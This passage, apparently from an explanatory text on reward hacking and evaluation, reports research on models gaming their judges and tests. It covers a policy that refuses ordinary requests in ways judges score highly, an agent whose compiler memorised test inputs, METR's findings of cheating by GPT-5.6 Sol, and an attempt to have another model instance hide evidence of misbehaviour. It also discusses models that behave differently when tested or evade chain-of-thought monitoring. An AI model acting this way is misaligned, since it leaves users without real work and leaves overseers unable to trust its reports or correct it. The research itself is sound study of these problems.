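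Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem when used in training, since the gold judge's scores rose as well. But when the researchers read about 100 responses from one of the policies, they found it was refusing ordinary requests in a form that the judges rated highly. This 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6 per cent on the creative writing part of a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. GPT-4.1 wasn't used in the training, and the benchmark used different prompts and compared responses in pairs instead of scoring them singly. Policies built from two other base models did not do as well, so an exploit learned against one judge doesn't always work on another. But it did in this case, and the researchers discovered it only by reading the responses. A developer who relies on new labels should therefore get at least some of them from people.

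A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor substitute for this check. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the fine-tuned judges agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree but led to very different policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise found that accuracy on familiar data does not by itself predict how well a judge works in training.

The strongest evidence is direct measurement of the outcome, such as counting collisions, reading blood sugar or checking whether a sum is right. Wang could do this because the mathematics problems had known answers. This is the only grade of evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, although somebody still has to decide what to count and where to look.

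### Visible and hidden software tests

A test suite covers only some uses of a program, even though it seems to offer an easy, direct measurement because a computer can run the program and check the result. *Checking the Checkers* notes that researchers often treat such a checker as exact when it is still a proxy.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a data format parser to an operating system kernel. AI coding agents could see and run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination, as the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would do both in one query.

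Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Among tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length predicted the gap only loosely. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap, because they kept working towards the visible tests.

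Zhao and colleagues call any gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies similar behaviour, cautions that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones is not enough to show reward hacking, because the program may have bugs. In *SpecBench*, one agent submitted a supposed compiler that had memorised the test inputs, but many other failures occurred when features that worked alone were combined.

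*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting agents that cheat on programming problems. A language-model judge did very well in clear cases, and hidden tests added little. This appears to conflict with *SpecBench*, but the judge in *EvilGenie* assesses whether an agent cheated, while the hidden tests in *SpecBench* measure whether the program works. For a safety constraint, the first thing to check is whether the policy meets it, because a policy that is over budget is infeasible whether it exploited the cost record or merely failed to learn.

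### Cheating in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model METR had tested with the same setup, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

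| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three methods a robust measurement. A cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task honestly, so counting it as either a failure or a success means assuming the answer. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. All three methods also depend on detecting the cheating, because an undetected cheating run counts as an ordinary success.

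The cautious rule for a robot that a supervisor stops mid-run was to record the highest possible cost, but the cautious way to score a model that cheats is less obvious. Counting cheating as failure avoids overstating what the model can do but risks understating it, which would concern somebody worried about dangerous capabilities. METR turned to benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged from them that the model was not far beyond the existing state of the art in software and research tasks.

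More runs under the same conditions would have narrowed the intervals but not resolved the disagreement between the rows. Better barriers around the hidden tests and answers would have helped more, because fewer runs would then have needed a judgment call. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the observed rate depends on both the model and the setup.

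METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A developer may be able to block an evaluator's findings even when the measuring instrument is technically independent.

### Where the comparison with a critic fails

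A cost critic's error follows from choosing among imperfect estimates, and requires neither intent nor any representation of the critic in the policy. Much exploitation of judges also requires no intent. The judges in Wang's experiment accepted many wrong answers before training, and training made such answers more common. In one example, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41, but the judge accepted the fluent solution that contained the mistake.

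METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had shared incidents that included an attempt to have another instance of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A confidence bound holds for a frozen robot policy if the test conditions match those in service. The bound may not hold for a model that responds to signs of being tested. Such a model may behave differently in service even if the developer draws the test prompts from real use, because the test itself is a condition that is absent in service.

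The simulator experiments had a true cost to compare with the critic's prediction, but open-ended tasks have none. In the proxy–gold experiments, the gold model's score counts as the truth only by definition, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their three judges as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which measures reward hacking as the gap between the training reward and an independent quality score, warns that errors in the second score may change as the policy changes. If both scores become more inflated for the same bad answers, the measured gap will be too small. A small gap between two scores is therefore weaker evidence than a small gap between a critic's predictions and recorded collisions.

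### When the independent evaluator wears out

A sceptic may object that no evaluator stays independent for long. Its judgements gradually become part of training, as test layouts do when a developer reuses them after each failure, and the developer then needs a new evaluator.

This is right, but the speed depends on how much information the evaluator returns. In Wang's weakest pairing, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers had risen halfway from its starting level to 100 per cent after about 19 training steps. At 64 answers per step, that took about 1,200 scores. A developer who learns only whether each of five finished policies passed gets five yes-or-no results. These give training far less to exploit, though the test still has to allow for the chances they create to pass by luck.

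Renewing the evaluator helps up to a point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their curve to estimate the benefit of training a new proxy on fresh labels in each of k rounds instead of using one proxy throughout. At the same total distance, the gold score would be higher by

βd log k.

Because of the logarithm, going from four rounds to eight adds no more than going from one to two. Renewal also leaves the formula's α term unchanged, so it does not reduce the share of optimisation lost to noise. They had not tested this prediction and expected it to fail once the rounds became very short. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the deterioration, with smaller gains each time.

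The alternative is to keep some instruments out of training. METR was reassured that OpenAI had not trained GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces before answering, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. The reasoning remained useful for finding misconduct partly because training did not penalize misconduct found there. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. It thinks that distinguishing evasion from real improvement would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide.
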